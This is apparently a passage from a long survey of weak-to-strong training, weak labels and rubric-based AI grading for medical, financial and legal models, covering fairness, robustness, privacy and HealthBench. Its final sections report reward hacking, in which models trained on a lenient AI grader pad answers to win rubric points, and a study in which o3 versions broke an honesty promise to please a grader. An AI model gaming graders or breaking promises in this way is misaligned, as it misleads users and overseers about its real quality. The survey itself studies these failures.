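In the same study, PGR was 0.18 on the task of recognising unsafe requests. Combining the votes of several supervisors raised the student's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.4%, but PGR fell slightly, to 0.17, because voting improved the supervisor's score by more than the student's.

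In biology, Chan and colleagues used their labels for the steps of arguments about genes to train a 4-billion-parameter model that scores such steps. When the model chose the best of eight arguments about a type of cell absent from its training data, the average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 64.0, compared with 55.6 for a majority vote of the arguments. Chan and colleagues describe this as weak-to-strong training, but their labellers included a 32-billion-parameter model, and all of them had access to the true final answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from noisy step labels, but not that it can surpass a less capable supervisor.

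In closely related work in medicine, Dunnmon and colleagues trained classifiers using simple rules, but those rules used information from doctors' reports.

All of the experiments described here use tasks with known answers, which the researchers hide from the student and then use to score it. Calculating PGR requires a test set and a ceiling model, and both need true labels. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until late in the project. A developer in a field without true labels would have to choose the weight $\alpha$, the stopping point and the filtering rule without this feedback.

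In most of these experiments, the supervisors learned from true labels, so their mistakes came mainly from limited ability. A hospital or bank might not have true labels. A small model trained on pathologists' diagnoses, court rulings or medical bills would make the same kind of mistakes, and would also learn to predict those records rather than the truth. If a hospital trained both the supervisor and the ceiling model on pathologists' labels and tested the student on more of them, a PGR of 1 would mean only that the student had learned to diagnose melanoma as pathologists do, including their overdiagnosis.

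Loans offer a fairer test because their outcomes eventually become known. A bank could train a small model on loans with known outcomes, have it label recent loans, train a larger model on those labels, and wait two years to see which model was more accurate. This would test the method on answers nobody had during training, but only for applicants the bank accepted.

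## Do weak labels also pass on fairness, robustness and privacy?

The tests in the last section mostly measured accuracy. A hospital or bank would also want to know whether a student model trained on a small model's labels treats groups fairly, performs well on unusual inputs and keeps its training records private.

Sun and colleagues tested this with two language models from the open Pythia family, one with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million. The small model learned from true labels and then supervised the large one. The researchers used a different dataset for each property:

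- Fairness: records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the two groups are men and women.
- Robustness to new styles: sentences from film reviews, rewritten in other styles such as Shakespearean English. The model decides whether each is positive or negative.
- Robustness to attack: six language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Five attack programs had altered the inputs to fool a model, for example with typos or swapped words.
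- Privacy: 10,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron, from a collection that includes phone, credit card and Social Security numbers.

The researchers trained each pair of models in three ways. First, they trained both models only to do the task. Second, they trained the small model with a constraint to make it fairer, more robust or more private, then trained the student on its labels without one. Third, they trained both models with the constraint.

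### How the constraints work

For fairness, Sun and colleagues aimed for demographic parity, or equal rates of positive answers in both groups. They added a term to the training penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\,(a_i - \bar{a})\,f(x_i)\Big]$$

$\ell$ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer, $a_i$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, $\bar{a}$ is the average of $a_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. The added term measures the covariance between group and answer. If half the people are men ($a_i = 1$) and the model says yes to 30% of men and 10% of women, the term averages $0.05\lambda$. If the rates are equal, it is zero. As written, the term becomes negative if the model says yes to women more often than men, so too large a $\lambda$ would make the model favor women.

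For robustness to attack, they trained on each input $x$ together with an altered version $x'$:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

They chose $\lambda$ = 0.3. The formula assumes that the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a typo in a film review, but in a lease, changing one letter can turn "the tenant may not sublet" into "the tenant may now sublet".

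To make the model robust to new styles, they added random noise to its word embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. The model trains on $e(x) + z$, where $e(x)$ is the embedding and $z$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$. They wanted the model to give the same answer when the wording shifts slightly.

For privacy, they used *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure. For every set $S$ of possible results,

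$$P(\mathcal{A}(D_1)\in S) \le e^{\lambda}\,P(\mathcal{A}(D_2)\in S) + \delta$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at zero, including someone's email in the training data can make any given result at most about 11% more likely. Here, a smaller $\lambda$ means a stricter constraint. To meet the constraint, the training procedure calculates how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a set limit, averages the changes and adds random noise.

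When Sun and colleagues constrained the student, they used the weak label in place of $y$. A developer could therefore apply all four constraints without any true labels, but the fairness penalty also requires knowing each person's group.

### What the student gained

The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' rates of positive answers, and both kinds of robustness as the share of correct answers on the altered text. For privacy, they gave a model the start of an email from its training data and measured how much of the real continuation it reproduced. This is the extraction rate, and lower is better.

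They counted a property as generalizing from weak to strong if the student did better on it than its supervisor and if the large model trained on true labels did better still. The table shows where this happened, with the supervisor's figure before the student's where both are available.

| Property | No constraint | Supervisor constrained | Both constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No, though both models became fairer | Yes |
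| Robustness to new styles | Yes | Yes (72% to 75%) | Yes |
| Robustness to attack | Yes (supervisor 71%) | No (supervisor 78%, student no better) | Yes |
| Privacy (extraction rate) | No (18% to 45%) | No (14% to 44%) | No (14% to 26%) |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint, and the version that Sun and colleagues published in 2026 reports the same overall pattern.

The robustness results partly reflect general ability. A larger model that understands all text better will get more restyled sentences right, even if restyling lowers its score by as many points as the small model's. Comparing how much each model's score drops from ordinary to altered text would separate robustness from general ability.

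Constraining both models was the only strategy that worked for fairness and both kinds of robustness. But this strategy also trains the student directly for the property, so the result doesn't show how much the supervisor's labels contributed. One check would be to constrain only the student and train it on labels from an unconstrained supervisor. If that worked equally well, a developer wouldn't need to constrain the supervisor.

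The constraints for fairness and robustness to attack lowered accuracy on the task by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Unfairness fell by up to 60%, or three points, which implies that the gap between men and women shrank from about five points to two. Adding a small amount of the confidence term from the original weak-to-strong experiments, which reinforces the student's own answers, improved both properties further. Larger amounts tended to worsen both.

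The pattern held for fairness and robustness to new styles when Sun and colleagues tried a 70-million-parameter supervisor and a 1-billion-parameter student. It failed for robustness to attack, where neither size of student improved on the larger supervisor as expected, even with both models constrained. They suggest that the student may already be able to learn this robustness by itself, or that the difference in size affects what it learns. The larger supervisor was also more robust to begin with, which left less room for improvement. A developer therefore can't assume that a better supervisor will produce a larger gain.

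### Why privacy behaves differently

Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. In this experiment, even the large model trained on true labels with the privacy constraint was no more private than the small model. The researchers' definition requires that large model to be more private than the small one, so no student could have met it.

The researchers also had to measure privacy on different data for each model. They tested every model's fairness and robustness on the same held-out cases. Leakage concerns the records a model trained on, so they tested each model for it on its own training emails. The student's emails were a second set that the supervisor had never trained on, and the supervisor's privacy guarantee doesn't cover them.

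Suppose a hospital uses differential privacy to train a small model on 5,000 patients' notes. The small model then labels the notes of 100,000 other patients, and the hospital trains a large model on those labeled notes. The first 5,000 patients keep their protection, because a differential privacy guarantee extends to anything computed from the small model's answers. The other 100,000 have no such protection unless the hospital also trains the large model with differential privacy.

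Constraining the student lowered its extraction rate from 44% to 26%, which is still high for a collection containing credit card numbers. Sun and colleagues also tried an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data, and the student was again no more private than its supervisor. Neither attack requires true labels, so a hospital can test for privacy directly instead of assuming it carried over.

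### Would the results hold in a hospital or a court?

As in most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor learned from true labels. A hospital might have only pathologists' opinions or medical bills to use as labels, and the constraints can't correct errors in them. For example, training on altered images could teach a small model to repeat a pathologist's overdiagnosis even when the image is blurred.

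Demographic parity can also be the wrong goal. In the hospital software that used cost as a proxy for medical need, about 12% of the patients were Black, and a model trained on total costs gave them 14% of the top places. A model trained on chronic conditions gave them 27%, so the cost label already put them at a disadvantage. Enforcing parity would have made this slightly worse by reducing their share from 14% to 12%.

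The models are small by current standards, and none of the four datasets is clinical or legal. Ye and colleagues did test weak-to-strong training on a legal task, but they measured how well the student did the task, not whether it was fair or private. Sun and colleagues also chose the strength of the attack constraint by comparing scores on the test data, which requires true labels and probably makes the results look slightly too good.

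The study's use of datasets with true labels is reasonable, because researchers need those labels to find out whether a method works. The attack results also cover six tasks and five attack programs. The main pattern held over a range of constraint strengths and with a 6.9-billion-parameter student, although the researchers couldn't test privacy at that size because their training method ran on only one processor.

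The same pattern held for a second measure of fairness, equal sensitivity across groups. This addresses part of the objection to parity. It doesn't help if the labels are biased, because sensitivity is then the share of recorded positives that the model finds, rather than of actual positives.

The study is good evidence that a developer can make a student fairer and more robust with little loss of accuracy, but weak evidence that the labels alone pass on these properties. It makes sense for a hospital to constrain the student directly and test it on the hospital's own patients.

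### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar cases

In the test with rewritten film reviews, the supervisor labelled ordinary sentences like those it was trained on, and only the test sentences were unusual. A hospital may instead want to use a small model trained on one clinic's scans to label another clinic's scans.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. The student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds.

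They then tried more natural shifts, using the old image classifier AlexNet as the supervisor and a much stronger image model as the student. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Images to label | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, three weighted supervisors | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
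| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

With one supervisor, the student recovered about 61% of the performance gap on everyday photographs but only about 3% on the tissue slides. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the corrupted photographs better isolate the effect of a shift. A likely reason for the failure is that the supervisor's mistakes on unfamiliar images follow a pattern. If it mislabels slides with a particular tint, for example, the student can learn to mislabel them too.

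The fourth column shows the researchers' remedy, RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted blend of several supervisors' answers:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\ \sum_{i}\theta_i\, f_{w_i}(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1$$

Here $f_s$ is the student, $f_{w_i}$ is supervisor $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that supervisor's weight. At first the supervisors have equal weights, and the student trains only on cases where they all agree. The procedure then alternates between adjusting the student to match the supervisors' weighted blend and adjusting the weights so that the blend matches the student. The agreed cases come first because the procedure would otherwise give the most weight to whichever supervisor happened to resemble a poorly trained student.

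RAVEN usually gave the most accurate supervisor the largest weight, although it used no true labels. Jeon and colleagues report that on images it recovered 55% more of the performance gap than an equal blend of supervisors did. Average accuracy on the three shifted datasets was 49.7% with the equal blend, 52.0% with RAVEN and 84.1% with training on true labels.

RAVEN can't always be relied on to find the best supervisor, because Li and Cai show that unlabelled data may not contain enough information to choose the right weights. It also can't detect errors that all the supervisors share, and the three in the main test probably shared many, because they differed only in their random starting points. Jeon and colleagues also trained supervisors on data from different hospitals, cameras or periods. On average, these supervisors were right 47.4% of the time, and the student trained with RAVEN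 was right 51.2% of the time.

One test of medical knowledge used a supervisor trained on Indian medical exam questions to label American ones. The supervisor labelled only 25.7% correctly, about the same as guessing among four options. A medical language model with 70 billion parameters reached 27.6% with one supervisor's labels, 27.7% with RAVEN and 36.4% with true labels. The model could learn almost nothing from labels this poor, so the test is weak evidence of what a competent supervisor could do.

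Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely disrupt a student model's training under this kind of shift. The labelling criteria can change as well as the cases, as they did when pathologists lowered their threshold for diagnosing melanoma. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test weak supervision when the labelling changes.

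### When the finished student meets unfamiliar cases

A student can also do well on cases like those it trained on and then fail elsewhere. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using models that predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The supervisors had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. They used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness, each with its own prompts and way of collecting preferences. They trained each pair of models on one dataset and tested it on the others in the same category.

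In one case, a student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another. With a different training method, the student was 9.95 points ahead of its supervisor on a new dataset but 15.67 points behind on the original. To detect such trade-offs, Le and colleagues calculate a net score by taking the student's lead on the new dataset and subtracting any deficit on the original.

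They also found a student whose performance gap recovered was over 15 on its original dataset, where 1 would normally be excellent, but whose net score on another dataset was −0.39 points. A performance gap recovered as large as 15 usually means that the supervisor was already almost as good as the model trained on true labels. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so even a small improvement produces a very large value.

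Le and colleagues suspect that training on one set of weak labels damages general knowledge that the student had before. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before this training and penalises the student for moving away from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda D$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for differing from the weak labels. $D$ is the average squared difference between the internal numbers that the student and the frozen copy compute for the same answers. In one case, this raised the student's lead on a new dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points.

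ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it didn't always prevent a failure. One student trained with it beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the original dataset and by 4.69 on a second, but fell 2.61 behind on a third. So a law firm that trained a student on its tax lawyers' ratings would still have to test it on employment disputes before using it for them.

### When a group is rare in the data

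A *spurious correlation* is a link in the training data between the right answer and a feature that doesn't determine it. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a model can learn to recognise grass instead of cows, and will then do badly on the few cows in a desert. In medicine, the misleading feature might be the make of scanner or the patient's skin colour. Average accuracy can be high even when a model does badly on a small group, so researchers also report accuracy for the group on which it does worst.

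Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed how such clues affect a student. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority group's share of the supervisor's labelled data, $\eta_u$ its share of the unlabelled data that the student trains on, and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data. In a simplified case of their model, with plentiful unlabelled data and a student that represents the groups quite differently from its supervisor, the errors are proportional to

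$$\text{supervisor: } p + s(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + s(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

The number $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the amount of group-related detail in the supervisor's predictions. The number $s$ measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor.

Suppose $p$ is 2, $s$ is 20, the minority makes up 40% of the labelled data, and the test is evenly balanced. The supervisor's error is then 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2. If the minority also makes up 40% of the unlabelled data, the student's error is 1. If it makes up only 10%, the student's error is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's. More unlabelled data with the same 10% share wouldn't help.

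Tests of the theory used four image collections, with ten pairs of models on each. One collection shows water birds over water and land birds over land, with the backgrounds swapped for 5% of the birds. Another contains faces in which age and gender nearly always go together. Three of the four collections have a clearly defined worst group.

When the supervisor was trained on balanced labels, raising the minority's share of the unlabelled images increased the student's gain over its supervisor on the worst-performing group in 29 of 30 comparisons. When the supervisor was trained on the original, unbalanced labels, balancing the unlabelled images reduced that gain in 22 of 30. The supervisor and the test stayed the same, so the smaller gain means those students were less accurate on the worst-performing group.

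Collecting more data from missing groups, a common response to unfair models, may not help if the supervisor labels those groups poorly. If a skin-cancer supervisor was trained on few lesions on dark skin, having it label thousands more may mostly give the student wrong labels to learn from. It would probably be better to pay specialists to label some of those lesions and train the supervisor on them first.

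Liu and colleagues also propose a second round of training for when the two shares differ. The student keeps only the cases on which it is most confident and trains on their weak labels again, with the penalty

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the student's probability for the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 1%, the usual penalty is 4.6. With $q$ at 0.7 it is about 1.4, so a wrong label that the student strongly doubts has less influence.

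The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With an unbalanced supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, accuracy on the worst group was an average of 32% higher than with ordinary weak-to-strong training on the bird images, and about 4% higher on each of the other two collections.

In that situation, the method works partly by leaving out minority cases, because the student is most confident about the majority. This can help the minority when most of its weak labels are wrong, but it could also leave out the few correct ones. Checking whether the worst group has benefited requires correct labels for enough of its members and information about who belongs to which group, which the method doesn't need during training.

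## Can written criteria and AI graders replace an answer key?

The labels discussed so far are mostly short answers such as "melanoma" or "default". Much professional work consists of longer answers, such as advice to a patient or a memo about a lease, and two good answers to the same question may share few sentences. Experts therefore often write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question, and an AI grader checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The points for each criterion add up to a score, which can serve as a test result or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

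### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My father is 68. He's had pressure in his chest for 20 minutes and he's sweating. Should I give him an antacid?" A doctor might write these criteria:

| What the answer contains | Points |
|---|---|
| Advice to call an ambulance immediately | +10 |
| A warning that this could be a heart attack | +6 |
| Advice not to drive him to hospital | +4 |
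| Advice to wait and see whether an antacid works | −8 |
| Medical terms without an explanation | −2 |

The chatbot replies that this could be a heart attack, but that an antacid is worth trying, and that the user should call an ambulance if the pressure hasn't gone in 15 minutes. The usual score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reply earns 6 points and loses 8, so it scores −2 out of 20, or −10%. A lenient grader might also award the 10 points for the ambulance, since the reply does mention one. The score would then be 8 out of 20, or 40%. Overlooking the word "immediately" adds 50 percentage points.

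In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train with a version of the formula that also gives points for avoiding mistakes and divides by all the points, positive and negative. The reply then scores 8 out of 30 (27%), and a blank reply scores 10 out of 30 (33%). The two formulas always rank answers to the same question in the same order.

### HealthBench

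The best-known medical test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries and that its seven themes include emergencies and asking for missing information. OpenAI still tests new models on it, as in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

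OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

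### How closely could any grader match physicians?

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians. Each of the 29,511 cases combined a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and exactly two physicians judged nearly every one. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. As with the pathologists and their slides, they mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones.

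Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the judgments by source, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4%, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad answers, because the calculation has no separate term for the answer. The split rate gives a rough way to separate the two. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, disagreement contributes half of that, or about 0.11, to a total variance of 0.18. So about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement about the same answer, and just over 20 are differences between answers.

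Choosing different physicians would probably not reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Clearer, more complete questions might help more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and some questions leave out facts on purpose to test whether the model asks for them.

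This disagreement limits how often any grader can match an individual physician. Even a perfect grader, one that always gives the verdict most physicians would give, will sometimes differ from a physician chosen at random. If physicians divide evenly on 45% of cases and agree on the rest, two of them will disagree 22.5% of the time, and the perfect grader will match the chosen physician 77.5% of the time. If they instead divide 87 to 13 on every case, two physicians will disagree about as often, but the perfect grader will match 87% of the time. Any other pattern with the same disagreement rate gives a match rate between these two. A grader that matches individual physicians 80% of the time may therefore be close to the limit, and a claim of 95% on cases like these would be suspicious.

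Borgohain and Mariathas think that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 probably reflects this limit rather than a weakness of the model. This is plausible, but average agreement can't prove it. A grader could agree with physicians as often as they agree with one another and still misjudge some cases where every physician agrees, such as an answer that delays an ambulance. Reporting results separately for unanimous cases would reveal those mistakes.

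### Rubrics for finance and law

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test built with 182 finance and legal professionals. Its questions resemble those clients ask, such as whether to sue or go to arbitration. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points. A criterion is worth 8 or more only if an answer would be inadequate without it. One negative criterion penalises discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Each criterion should test one thing and contain everything the grader needs to know. Independent experts later agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid.

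Two experts and several AI graders then marked answers to 101 of the questions. The kappa for agreement was 0.589 between the two experts and 0.603 between the experts and OpenAI's o4-mini. Results were less encouraging in *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests models on long financial tasks carried out on a computer. Giving the AI grader a rubric raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but the grader still consistently overrated AI-written work.

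The table also includes *ProfBench* (2025), which covers finance, consulting, chemistry and physics. The HealthBench scores come from a comparison in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Questions | Criteria | Best score | Best score on the hard subset | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 60% | 35% | February 2026 |
| PRBench, finance | 600 | 10,264 | 51% | 39% | November 2025 |
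| PRBench, law | 500 | 9,092 | 50% | 37% | November 2025 |
| ProfBench | 80 | 2,448 | 66% | – | October 2025 |

These scores are for models from 2025, and newer models probably do better. Most answers earn some of the points, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that half of the answers were right. Scores on PRBench's hard subset are low by design, because Akyürek and colleagues chose the questions on which the tested models had done worst.

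### Training on rubrics

To train on a rubric, a developer has the model write several answers to each question and rewards the ones the AI grader scores above that question's average. Lyu and colleagues did this with 7,034 medical questions from real chatbot users. Three physicians chose the better of two answers to each question, and all three agreed only 55% of the time. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric that matched the majority's choice, and physicians revised it until two of them accepted it. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2 per question. Lyu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model, using a larger Alibaba model as the grader.

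| Training | HealthBench, hard subset | HealthBench, all | Separate test of medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| Rubrics drafted by AI | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 |
| Rubrics revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Rubrics based on written principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |

The AI drafts alone produced most of the improvement on the hard subset. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on that subset, 4.1 on all of HealthBench and 6.9 on medical reasoning. HealthBench also uses rubrics and an AI grader, so some of the gain may come from learning what tends to score well on rubrics. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made answers safer and more helpful, and improved problem solving less.

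A developer may not need new criteria for every question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained models using a reusable set of criteria and selected the relevant ones for each question. These models did about as well as those trained on HealthBench's own criteria.

### Feedback guided by written principles

Another way to save experts' time is to write general principles and have an AI model apply them. The AI company Anthropic popularised this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The company wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to judge which of two answers was less harmful. These judgments replaced human ones in training.

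Lyu and colleagues adapted the idea for medicine. They grouped similar criteria from the physicians' rubrics and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles, sorted by the question's urgency, the degree of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. For example, if a serious question can't be settled without examining the patient, the answer should acknowledge this and avoid a definite diagnosis. For each new question, GPT-5.1 picks the relevant principles, about 23 on average, and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria for the grader.

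On the same 7,034 questions, these rubrics worked about as well as those that physicians had revised one by one. They also let Lyu and colleagues add the 16,872 further questions without more work from physicians. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 15.0 to 33.4 on the hard subset of HealthBench.

However, a principle can't supply a missing fact. If the principle is to adjust a drug's dose for poor kidney function, the grader still has to know the right dose.

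### Questions the grader can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the grader's own knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Experts then judged six models' answers to these questions and to 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Five of the models also graded each answer as correct or incorrect. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between the experts and one of these graders, GPT-4o.

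| What GPT-4o had in front of it | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was barely better than chance at grading answers to questions it had got wrong itself. The result was broadly the same when it chose the correct answer from a pair. On questions it couldn't answer, kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with an expert's. These models date from 2024, and newer ones can answer many more finance questions. But developers also want to grade newer models on harder questions, where the same problem can recur.

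The reference answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five graders was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with an expert's reference, and 0.21 with a plausible but wrong one. With references that GPT-4o wrote and experts verified, agreement was 0.61, so experts can save time by checking references instead of writing them. The check is still necessary, because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

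A rubric can do the same job as a reference answer if its criteria are specific enough. In one of the finance questions, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023 for a total of $21,000. The expense for 2023 covers nine months and comes to $7,875. A grader that can't do the accounting can still check the criterion "gives an expense of $7,875", but not "calculates the expense correctly". Someone has to know the answer to write the first criterion. If nobody knows whether a court will enforce a contract clause, a grader can use a rubric to check that an answer cites the relevant cases, but not whether its conclusion is right.

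### Graders that make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI graders give higher scores to models that resemble them. The paper measures resemblance with a version of kappa, which compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would if they had the same accuracies but made their mistakes independently. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models give the same answer 80% of the time, their resemblance is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

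Nine graders, working without an answer key, judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions, which showed roughly how accurate each model was. One grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model was right on 41% of the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model on 51%.

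Models that were more similar to the grader tended to receive higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this arises because accurate models resemble each other, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. These correlations don't prove that similarity raises scores, but shared errors could explain them. If a grader and a medical chatbot both learned the same outdated guideline, the grader will mark the outdated advice as correct.

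Many rankings don't let a model grade itself, to avoid favouritism. *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because of signs that it overrated its own work. This precaution is sensible, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't enough, since a different grader may make many of the same mistakes as the model it grades.

### Learning to please the grader

A grader's mistakes do more damage in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for any answer that the grader overrates. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate one. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of which was used in training, checked the results.

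Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. With the cheap grader on medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely covered the right topic. Giving the chatbot 10 points for mentioning an ambulance is an example.

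The model trained with the cheap grader also got worse on HealthBench after step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the better grader kept improving.

A better grader didn't solve everything, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel compared a model's answers before and after medical training with the better grader. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

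The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A model can earn those points by writing more, and the trained model's answers were longer and contained more false claims. A developer can add criteria that penalise errors, but nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong. The panel also consists of AI models, which may penalise length more than patients would, but the drop in factual correctness is still worrying in a medical model.

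Lyu and colleagues' models, by contrast, also improved on a general test of difficult requests, where the smaller model's score rose from 15.0 to 41.2. One possible reason is that Lyu and colleagues usually stopped training within 20 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues continued for hundreds. The two studies also used different models and rubrics, so the comparison doesn't establish how long training can safely last.

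A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful answers, a model that wants a high grade behaves the same as one that wants to help the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task.

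The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. For a version from late in the run, the copy that had learned the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did on a set of 14 coding tests.

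This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. It is only indirect evidence about medicine, finance and law, because the run focused on general capabilities, the tests mostly involved code, and finished products also go through safety training. If a medical model did become more sensitive in this way, a high score from a similar AI grader would not show that the model gives good advice when no grader is involved.

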